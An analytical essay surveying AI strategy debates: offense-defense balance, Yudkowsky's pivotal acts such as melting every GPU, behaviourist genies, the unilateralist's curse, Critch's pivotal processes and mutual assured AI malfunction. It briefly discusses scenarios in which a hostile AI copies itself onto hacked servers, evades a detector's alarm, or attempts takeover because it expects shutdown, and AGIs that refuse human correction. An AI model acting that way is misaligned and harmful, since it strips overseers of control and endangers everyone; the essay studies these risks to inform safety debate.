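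### When defence catches up with attack

Steering research towards defences helps only if those defences can work. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. It uses contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, more investment by both sides favours the attacker when they are spending little and the defender when they are spending a lot.

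A simplified version of the software case, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, the attacker and the defender are equally good at finding them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
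| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the defender has missed nearly every flaw the attacker finds. The defender eventually wins because the number of flaws is limited and repairs are permanent, so later there are hardly any unrepaired flaws left to find. If each update added new flaws, or if customers didn't install the repairs, as happened with Log4j, the defender might never reach that point.

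*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that there is no such thing as an offence-defence balance. It points out that engineers usually make technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, which would be a bad idea with potentially catastrophic AI or biotechnology. This is also a problem for the table, because real defenders improve partly by surviving attacks, and they couldn't do that if the middle rows were fatal.

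Some defences need only one supplier. A software company that repairs flaws before it releases a program protects every customer without asking them to do anything, and a state with good disease monitoring can warn the rest of the world about an outbreak. Others also need people to adopt them. One firm can design a better air filter, which Bostrom counts as mainly protective, but building owners have to install it.

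### Could good AI protect the world from bad AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that if many organisations build AGI, the well-behaved systems would fail to stop the dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attackers may have the advantage, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to give it the power it needs. In some cases, the only adequate defence is to prevent the dangerous AGI from being built.

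Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three remaining options, all extreme:

- forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, which would be a pivotal act, a single action large enough to end the danger
- relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction
- building a massive defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe

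He thinks some of these may be technically possible but that people are unlikely to carry them out. Responsible developers would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively, and mistakes could be disastrous.

otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider the same hope and assume that developers can make AI do what its owners intend. They think that law would still hold the defenders back. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but might have few legal options outside them. An AI police force could act only within its own territory and after a crime. An AI army that acted abroad could start a war. Meanwhile, a hostile AI could steal money, copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people to help it. The defenders would have some advantages of their own, including lawful access to money, staff and public trust.

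otto.barten and Martin recommend several layers of defence, since an attack that gets through one may fail at the next. If four independent layers each stop 80 percent of attacks, only 0.16 percent get through all four. But they warn that victory in one domain may be enough for a takeover. If the domains are cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each, their chance of holding all three is only 86 percent. otto.barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain.

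*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* uses the example of an AI guarding a house to explain why defense is difficult. Another AI could cut off the house's power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To prevent this, the guard would have to monitor and control an area far larger than the house, perhaps the entire world. This resembles Bostrom's conclusion about policing, except that the AI would do the surveillance.

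Attackers can face the same arithmetic. If an attack takes 20 steps and defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker has a 12 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Noticing one step is enough if the defenders can then stop the attack or punish the attacker severely enough to deter others. Deterrence works on a government that wants to survive, but it may not work on the apocalyptic residual or on an AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway. otto.barten and Martin think such an AI might reasonably gamble on a takeover attempt that would probably fail.

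How long these defences would last also depends on how capable AI becomes. In a comment on the otto.barten and Martin post, Seth Herd argues that the measures it proposes could work against AGI but not against a much more intelligent system that could invent new weapons and strategies. He expects them to provide months or years of safety, which he thinks might still be crucial. otto.barten replied that researchers have no consensus on whether attack or defence would win, and that people should prepare for both.

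## Could an engineering-only AI give one actor the means to end the danger?

One of Byrnes's extreme options was for a single group to forcibly stop everyone else from building AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long argued that somebody will have to do something on that scale. He also thinks the odds would be poor with an AI that thinks only about engineering, but better than with one that thinks about minds. If he is right, something close to a science-only AI could let one actor protect everyone.

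### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls such a step a pivotal act. In *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia he helped to create, he defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Most achievements that people call important don't meet this definition. Curing cancer doesn't, and neither does proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, because AI would be just as dangerous afterwards. People would hope for results like these from a science-only AI, so it could be a great scientific success without being pivotal.

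He compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. A red ace is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that turns out well, and a black ace is one that destroys everything of value. The dealing goes on until an ace appears, so taking out an ordinary card makes no real difference. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

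A pivotal act has to make most of the difference by itself. Yudkowsky keeps the definition this strict because people are tempted to stretch it. For example, a researcher who wants an AI safety grant but would rather study unemployment among lorry drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step might be true, but unemployment would be one small influence among many. Even a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies, much like the one Bostrom describes, is only a borderline case on Yudkowsky's list.

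Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI killing everyone. Researchers then narrowed it to good events because they had no short name for the actions that would win. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the term "pivotal act" spread quickly after 2020, and most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition. Many of them use it only for an act that ends the period in which someone else's AI could destroy the world. Arbital's definition also includes acts that greatly improve the odds but leave the danger in place for a while.

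### Why he thinks no weak act would be enough

Yudkowsky's main statement of the argument is MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He had already discussed parts of it with Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI governance, in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Many groups will eventually be able to build an AI that could kill everyone. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five other actors to have this ability two years after the leader gets it.
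2. If the leading developers all hold back, they only gain time, because weaker groups need less computing power every year.
3. A developer that builds only a harmless AI doesn't stop the others either. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also harmless.
4. Someone with an early lead therefore has to use AI to stop everyone else. In the best case, he thinks, only a few actors would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years.
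5. Stopping the others takes great power, because they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them and don't want to stop. If human ability were enough, someone could do it today.
6. An AI that can do what people can't is powerful enough to be dangerous. It would be safe only if its designers had made it safe, much as a nuclear reactor core melts down unless its operators maintain it.

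Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that no act is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to end the danger. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AI that did the necessary engineering with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. But the developers couldn't practise over a thousand tries, because people would notice a failed attempt to destroy the world's AI chips.

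The weakest step in the argument is that if people can't do this unaided, only a dangerous AI can. People can also use narrow AI, which is far better than they are at one task and harmless at the rest. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a later conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts* (2022), Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold can't invent the new concepts an engineer would need, or do anything with them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get narrow systems to do more of the work. Yudkowsky replied that companies would settle for easier profits elsewhere. He added that a second AI couldn't generate the missing training data, because developers wouldn't have enough data to train that one either.

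Yudkowsky also cites people's failure to find a weak pivotal act. That is some evidence, but only a fairly small community has looked, and he doesn't say publicly which act he considers easiest, so others can't check how much power it needs.

Governments might also be able to slow the spread of AI without help from superhuman AI. Ngo suggested that the United States and China could put a lot of pressure on other countries. He cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years. At that rate, a system that needed 10,000 chips would need about 230 seven years later. Yudkowsky accepted that governments with control of all the AI chips could keep something like a nuclear weapon locked up for seven years. But he expects AI to be harder to control than bombs, because it makes more money as it gets more powerful, until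 it reaches a lethal level that nobody has identified in advance.

### The least dangerous act that would work

If a pivotal act needs a dangerous AI, it makes sense to look for the act that asks least of it. Yudkowsky wants one that is powerful enough to work and as easy as possible to align, which means getting the AI to do what its developers intend without doing harm along the way. In his conversations with Ngo, he compared several kinds of work:

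| What the AI does | Danger, in Yudkowsky's view | Could it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proves theorems that a computer can check | Lowest | He knows of no proof that would save the world |
| Analyses data from experiments that it didn't design or run | Somewhat higher | He knows of no such act |
| Designs nanotechnology, machines built from individual molecules | Lethal if it goes wrong | Yes |
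| Solves the alignment problem | Higher still, because it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail | Possibly, but it would make more sense to do something easier first |

Yudkowsky said that if someone found a pivotal act that needed only proofs, he would switch to it immediately. His Arbital page discusses an isolated program that can only prove theorems its users have chosen in advance. The program could advance mathematics a great deal, but it wouldn't count as pivotal because safety research depends on many other things too.

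Ngo had suggested using AI for safety research because an AI that solves intellectual problems seems safer than one that acts in the world. Yudkowsky thinks this is a weak distinction, since people act on what the AI tells them. He also gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than mathematics:

- People have to understand and judge the answers, whereas a computer can check a proof.
- The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model the world.
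- It often has to design experiments, which means planning actions for the effects they will have.

Ngo thinks this is a matter of degree. Data from a particle collider reveals much less about the world than a body with eyes and ears does, and good science may need far less skill at influencing the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky thinks even a little of this skill requires most of the underlying machinery. He compared it to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million.

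The science-only proposal depends heavily on whether Ngo or Yudkowsky is right. On Ngo's view, developers could train an AI to be an excellent scientist with little ability to pursue goals in the world, while on Yudkowsky's, the AI would gain much of that ability even if developers didn't want it to.

### Melting every GPU

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build nanomachines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. GPUs are the chips that developers use to train and run most AI. Because they are spread across the world and their owners want to keep them, an army would have to invade dozens of countries to reach them all. The nanomachines could in theory destroy them without anyone's help.

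Melting the existing GPUs would not be enough, because companies would make more. Yudkowsky doesn't count even bombing every chip factory as pivotal, because within a generation people would rebuild the factories, or better algorithms would let them build AGI on the old chips. The nanomachines would therefore also have to stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, until people decided it was safe to continue.

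People can disagree about how long a delay must last to count as pivotal. For someone who expects a catastrophe within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give safety researchers 5 to 20 times as long to work, which could reasonably qualify.

Yudkowsky calls the plan to melt GPUs with nanomachines unrealistic and doesn't propose to carry it out. The nanomachines would have to work safely across the whole surface of the Earth, around people, bacteria and vital infrastructure, and he thinks some other act would be much easier to align. He uses GPU melting as a stand-in for that act because it needs slightly more power and is about as unacceptable politically. If someone is outraged by the example, he can honestly reply that he doesn't plan to do it.

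Developers could also find ways around the nanomachines. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, though more slowly. Chip designers could study how the nanomachines recognise a GPU and build one that looks like something else, and a developer could spread the work over thousands of home computers. An AI able to make the first machines could presumably respond to each of these moves, but each response would require it to understand more, and the minimal act was meant to limit how much it had to understand.

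### An AI that understands objects but not minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that might do such engineering with less risk. A "genie", in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviourist genie would model minds in no more detail than a short list of approved models allows. Hubinger, like Kumar and Garrabrant, was mainly concerned with models of people, but this restriction also covers other AIs, the genie's own programmers and, to some extent, the genie itself.

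The page's central claim, which it doesn't prove, is that an AI extremely good at understanding material objects and technology could still perform some important kinds of pivotal act. If so, restricting the AI to engineering would reduce several dangers, and developers could accept the lost abilities. The AI would be worse at manipulating its programmers, less likely to create detailed simulated people who could suffer, and less able to improve itself. Developers would still have to solve most of the usual problems, including how to make the AI accept correction.

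Designers could build an engineering-only AI in two ways. One is a system that detects whenever a problem is turning into a question about minds and uses only approved models to answer it. The other is a system whose algorithms people fully understand and whose abilities the designers have chosen one by one.

Both designs are difficult. The AI would have to notice when it was modelling anything that people had partly caused, which covers a great deal. In the second design, people might have to approve each new subject before the AI could think about it. If the AI requested one new subject per second, it would make 86,400 requests a day. At a minute per request, checking them would take 180 people working eight hours a day.

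Yudkowsky has suggested an alarm that goes off if an AI designing nanotechnology starts to think about minds. He wants the developers to stop the whole project if the alarm goes off, because if they only interrupt each such episode and carry on, one will eventually escape detection. An alarm that catches 95 percent of episodes has only a 36 percent chance of catching 20 in a row.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives reasons to doubt that training an AI to avoid dangerous topics would work. Topics overlap heavily in the real world, and nobody knows how to specify which are dangerous. Yudkowsky shares this doubt and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will find a way to design nanotechnology through thoughts too shallow to notice that the world contains people. He compares this to an AI that drives only red cars, which already has nearly everything it needs to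 drive a blue one.

A commenter on the behaviourist genie page objected that developers are unlikely to accept such a large loss of ability unless the world is already very well coordinated, in which case the world would have less need of a pivotal act. The commenter also thought that an AI that is safe only while it doesn't think about people probably has a deeper fault that will cause trouble in another way.

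### Could anyone build the machines in time?

Yudkowsky is confident that advanced nanotechnology is physically possible. Bacteria are already tiny machines that copy themselves, and he thinks machines made with strong covalent bonds could outperform them as aeroplanes outperform birds. He relies partly on the work of Eric Drexler, the engineer who wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems*.

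In Yudkowsky's scenario for a quick start, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. Someone mixes the proteins in a beaker, and they assemble into a tiny factory that builds better machines. He devised the scenario to show how a hostile AI could kill everyone, but a well-meaning developer in a hurry would need the same shortcut.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that the data needed to build nanobots can come only from experiments with nanotechnology. If so, even an extremely intelligent AI would have to spend a long time running experiments. AlphaFold's success doesn't settle the question, because proteins are an unusually easy case. They consist of a small set of building blocks that stick together predictably, and designers of new kinds of machine would have no such set.

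Yudkowsky told Ngo that people couldn't train a narrow AI to invent nanotechnology because real tests are expensive and simulating them would be impossibly expensive. His critics think the resulting lack of data would also hold back a much more intelligent system. Both sides therefore agree that data are scarce but disagree about how far intelligence can make up for it.

In one thought experiment, a team of human researchers can think about the problem for a billion years, with limited computing power and almost no relevant experiments. The person who proposed it guessed that the team would have a 40 percent chance of success, though nobody has real evidence for any number.

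Past forecasts are a reason for caution. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler predicted in 1995 that by 2026 the world would have complete molecular assemblers, uploaded human minds and a substantial part of its economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The failure is stronger evidence about how fast human engineers make progress than about how fast a much faster-thinking AI would. Other readers dispute that Drexler shares Yudkowsky's optimism, and describe him as careful about how much research would be necessary.

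If the laboratory work took six years and the leading developer was two years ahead, rivals would have their own AGI four years before the nanomachines were ready. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the act would come too late. But the same delay would hold back a hostile AI that wanted to use nanotechnology. The nanobots essay concludes that operators who wanted to could probably delay such machines by years and use the time to study very capable AI. They would need at least some cooperation from the rest of the world, so the plan would no longer depend on one actor. The delay also wouldn't stop a hostile AI from using other weapons, such as an engineered germ.

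### Targets, opponents and governments

An AI that knows nothing about psychology might be able to design a machine that recognises GPUs. The machine would also need to recognise human bodies to avoid hurting people, and that doesn't require a model of human thought either. But once owners started hiding their chips, finding them would require predicting where people hide things and what they would try next.

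The operators could do this part themselves and use the AI only as a designer. That would keep the AI ignorant of people, but the plan would then depend on the operators' own cunning, and they would have no obvious advantage over the people they were trying to outwit.

Another objection is that the nearest government would arrest the team as soon as the machines began to work, confiscate the AI, and use it for its own purposes. Every major power would want the technology, because anyone who could melt every GPU could probably also destroy other targets, or threaten to.

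Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't see a realistic way around this. He doesn't expect the owners of today's AI companies, or their governments, to knowingly agree to a pivotal act. The closest he comes is imagining the head of Google DeepMind forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Singapore, a small country, would then face furious states whose property it had just destroyed. A possible reply is that few states would threaten a country whose ally could melt any object it chose.

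That protection would exist only once the machines worked. Before then, the team would be weakest when its work became visible, and rival states might act on suspicion alone. That is one reason the AI researcher Andrew Critch opposes even planning such acts. If a major government ran the project, the team would no longer have to worry about arrest, but the government's rivals would have to decide whether to let it finish.

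### Copying researchers instead

Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, would avoid much of this conflict. It means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In an example on the Arbital page about pivotal acts, a behaviourist genie builds the scanner and the computers, and its operators use them to upload fifty human researchers and run them 10,000 times faster. If the operators were three months ahead of their rivals, each copy would have 2,500 years to work on AI alignment, for a total of 125,000 years of research.

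Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal even though it wouldn't by itself save anyone. The copies might fail to solve the problem, and if they succeeded, someone would still have to use the solution before a rival built a dangerous AI. But it would change the main obstacle, because the copies could work without hurrying and check their results repeatedly. The step would need only one laboratory, fifty volunteers and enough computers, and the operators wouldn't have to destroy anyone's property or find hidden chips.

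The example depends heavily on the genie's ignorance of minds. The genie has to understand an instruction to copy brains with as little error as possible, and work out how to do it without simulating whole human brains as tests. Checking that a copy thinks like the original seems to require a detailed model of a mind, so people would probably have to do that testing themselves. A copy with subtle damage might seem normal for a while and then suffer, or reason badly, for centuries of subjective time.

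The scanning technology would also be risky. The Arbital page lists a complete, very detailed scan of a human brain among its examples of existential catastrophe, because researchers could use it to work out the brain's algorithms and quickly build an unsafe AI modelled on them. The team would therefore have to keep its scans secret from anyone who might want to do this. It would also have to trust the fifty people it had uploaded, who would have 10,000 years to make their own plans during the one year the operators had to watch them.

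## If one actor can act alone, should it?

Even if one developer could stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, it would have to decide whether to do so, and it could be wrong about the benefits, the side effects or the safety of its own AI. Well-meaning people make such mistakes, and the more people who are able to act, the more likely it is that one of them will make one and act on it.

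### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to hunt, thinking a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference after he acted. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. In their model, several actors can each carry out an act that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and each will act only if it estimates that the act's value is above zero. Each estimate is the act's true value, V, plus a random error. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero, so no actor is biased towards acting.

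If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, an actor wrongly approves a harmful act with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N actors, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

This has the same form as the earlier formula for catastrophes, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 58 percent with five actors and 97 percent with twenty.

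When any one actor can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate of its value. As the group grows, that estimate gets further above the truth, even though the average of all the estimates gets more accurate. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize by the most.

A group can protect itself by changing who decides, though it then risks missing good acts. These figures apply the same assumptions to five actors, for a bad act worth −1 and a good act worth +1:

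| Rule | Group carries out the bad act | Group misses the good act |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring everyone's agreement prevents nearly all the bad acts but blocks most of the good ones, because the most pessimistic actor decides. Bostrom and his co-authors count this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it has the same weakness, so broad adoption can fail even when all the parties mean well.

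### How to lift the curse

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. It suggests several ways to do this.

Actors could share what they know, but sharing may itself cause the harm. If scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, they couldn't openly ask the world whether to publish their findings.

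An actor that can't consult the others should ask what the act is probably worth if they have all considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, the best rule for four actors is for each to act only if its estimate of the act's value is above 1, instead of above 0. With that rule, the chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 percent, while the chance that all four pass up an act worth +1 rises only from almost nothing to 6 percent.

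Actors could also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. They could obey existing laws, hold a vote, or estimate how a vote would go and follow the result. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. National laws help less when an act affects the whole world, because the nation most in favor of the act is the most likely to allow it.

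Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many advances came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. If the officials with access to the papers had voted on the leak, they would probably have stopped him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone.

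The authors answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fairer vote might have included the public, which could have supported Ellsberg. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by pushing people to act more. That would not make the curse helpful in a field that already rewards independence, as modern science does.

If only one developer has the means to carry out a pivotal act, N is 1 and the formula gives its lowest risk of a mistake. This may understate the risk because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, some actors lack the means only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never developed them. A developer that has built a machine to shut down its rivals probably decided long ago that this was a good idea, so it should also count the judgement of those who could have built one and chose not to.

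### What happens before anyone acts

In the model, an act is worth the same whoever does it. Andrew Critch thinks this is badly wrong for pivotal acts. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), he argued against any plan for an AI developer to shut down all its competitors by force, which for him includes hacking, destroying hardware, automated propaganda and threats. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he objects that the plan does harm for years before anyone can carry it out.

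Some of that harm would occur inside the company. It would have to hire people who accept hostility towards the rest of the world, and they would struggle to work with other organisations. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect that newcomers with ordinary opinions might betray the plan. If the team got a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before its rivals could defend themselves, even if it wasn't ready.

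Rivals would learn of the plan too, partly because staff change jobs. They would fear an attack on their property and perhaps on themselves, and they would race harder to get there first and impose their own ideas about safety. Critch adds that the head of a technology company would be nervous about employing people willing to attack other companies for the greater good, because one of them might walk out with the AI on a memory stick and use it against their own employer.

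Critch also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act skips a step. It starts from the claim that somebody has to stop the dangerous projects and concludes that the first developer to build AGI has to do it. Long before it builds AGI, the developer could show new AI abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to have tools that can destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

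### A pivotal process

Critch described his alternative in a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepts Yudkowsky's point that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to end the danger, but concludes that if any single actor strong enough to make the change is dangerous, many actors should each make part of it.

His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure. A network of emitters would stand ready to send electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics, at any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories.

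He thinks a process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else or require a staff who think like villains. He thinks the coordination is a better thing to attempt, though he doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky replied that the second proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked what "more secure" meant, and whether it required superhuman AI to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could hack it. The emitters would work only if somebody monitored every computer, and he described whoever did this as a global dictatorship. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring, whether drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen burning all GPUs as his example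 to be frank about how alarming any adequate measure would be.

A strong objection to the example is that if each country ran its own emitters, a developer could move to a country without any, just as an attacker can look for the one supplier that doesn't check its customers. Closing that gap would mean forcing the last country to join. This would differ from coercion by one actor acting alone, because many governments would have to agree before anyone used force, and any of them could object to how the others used it.

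Other readers found technical problems. One explained that engineers can already build systems that are almost impossible to hack, with fixed programs, very few inputs and several computers that check one another. But another doubted that a detector of rogue AI could be so simple, since it would need huge amounts of outside data and regular updates. An AI that broke into it could suppress the alarm while it moved to computers that the pulses couldn't reach. False alarms would also be dangerous, because non-nuclear pulse weapons probably rely on explosives, and firing one at a data centre in another country would look much like a missile strike.

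Yudkowsky also called the plan to give humanity hardware-destroying tools obviously impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more infectious or deadly to study them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in more detail that such a ban should be far easier than one on dangerous AI, because people understand plagues, no huge industry depends on the research, and scientists had already demonstrated alarming results. Yet in 2022 the world still hadn't banned the research.

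Critch said that as an outside observer he might bet the same way as Yudkowsky, but that giving up on institutions was unproductive. Another commenter thought the comparison might be misleading because germs threaten people more than they threaten governments, so a demonstration that an AI could overthrow a state might get a much faster response. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that he deserved to lose a little credit for his prediction, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still didn't expect a ban.

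Wentworth mainly objected that Critch listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting every major government to act together. He thought that aiming to act alone made success many times more likely, even after allowing for the reactions of rivals. Critch replied that this ignores the preparation for the act, which would inevitably cause years of fear.

### How rival states would respond

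Governments might intervene before a developer finishes its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other.

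Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state leading in AI endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the technology. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead so great that the other states survive only if it lets them. Rivals could therefore sabotage its work, starting with covert hacking that spoils the AI's training and going as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already deter one another in this way. To keep this deterrence stable, they want states to say clearly what would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them.

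According to the strategy, states have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme. Even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Good intentions would do little to protect a developer planning a pivotal act, because its AI would threaten other states whether the act succeeded or failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "threat of sabotage" regime as stable only if each side can see and damage what the others are building. Melting every GPU would require the kind of long secret project that this regime is meant to expose.

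*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the view it opposes, that states should race, as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

Now suppose that a state racing alone has a one-in-three chance of losing its project to sabotage and getting 0. On average it gets 2.7, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back, so neither has a reason to start. But a state that expects its rival to race and get away with it still does better by racing, with 2 instead of 0. The threat therefore works only if both sides already believe in it, which is one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections to MAIM. They also argue that MAIM would be temporary and could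 concentrate power. They list a preventive war, started by a state that fears its rival is about to win, among the catastrophic risks of a race.

MAIM is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. Any capable state could attack a project that it thought was dangerous, so the most alarmed state would determine whether an attack happened. If five states judged a harmless project as imperfectly as the actors in the model, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one attacked it. Transparency inside data centres would reduce this risk by making each state's estimate of the danger more accurate.

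### The power to stop everyone

A developer that can stop every other AI project can probably do much more. One commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* pointed out that to make a shutdown last, the team would need to defeat the world's armies or persuade every government to go along, and either would make the team a world government backed by AI. Wentworth suggested that propaganda by an AI might avoid a war. But a team that could use propaganda to change every government's policy would still have taken control of those governments.

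This worry applies even if the AI is obedient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the misuse of a perfectly obedient AGI as a separate catastrophic risk, in which a group or even an individual uses it to dominate the world. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. An AI that could fight, police and administer would remove that check. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could then make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow.

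Well-meaning developers would face the temptation too. Yudkowsky's example requires the nanomachines to keep suppressing AI until people decide that it is safe to continue. In practice, whoever controlled the machines would make that decision, and would have an obvious reason to keep concluding that it wasn't safe yet.

One commenter proposed a compromise that runs into the same difficulty. The developer would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to shut down dangerous projects, and act alone only if they failed to do so. Critics pointed out that the developer itself would decide when persuasion had failed. And if its AI was extremely good at persuasion, the governments' agreement might not mean much.

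### What the two sides disagree about

Despite their disagreement, Critch and Yudkowsky both expect unsafe AGI to be lethal and think the world has to change course. Whether a developer should act alone depends on how likely the attempt is to end well compared with not trying. If an attempt had a 20 percent chance of ending well, someone who put the world's chance of surviving without it at 5 percent would try it, but someone who put that chance at 60 percent would not.

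Critch's argument about intentions adds a harm that planning the act can cause even if the act never becomes possible. If planning lowers the world's other chances by a fifth, through fear and racing, and only one such plan in ten produces a usable machine, the pessimist's overall estimate rises only from 5 percent to 5.6 percent, and the plan is a clear loss for the optimist. If fewer than one such plan in sixteen produced a usable machine, even the pessimist would do better not to start. These numbers are invented, but they show how much of the benefit fear and racing could cancel.

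**How much time is left** affects both sides of this comparison. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a defender of pivotal acts expected the first AGIs to destroy the world within a few years unless someone intervened, and expected careful developers to be slower than careless ones. On that view, every extra step a careful developer must take adds to the danger. The defender compared this to the US drug regulator's restrictions on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. Another commenter expected AI to develop more smoothly, so that many small changes could add up, and gave pivotal acts a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution.

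The microbiologists at Asilomar needed roughly eight months to go from a pause to agreed rules. Yudkowsky expects the leading AI developer to be between three months and two years ahead of its rivals, so eight months would fit within the longest lead but not the shortest. The microbiologists also belonged to a single profession and wanted an agreement, whereas an AI treaty would have to include governments and companies that stand to lose a lot of money.

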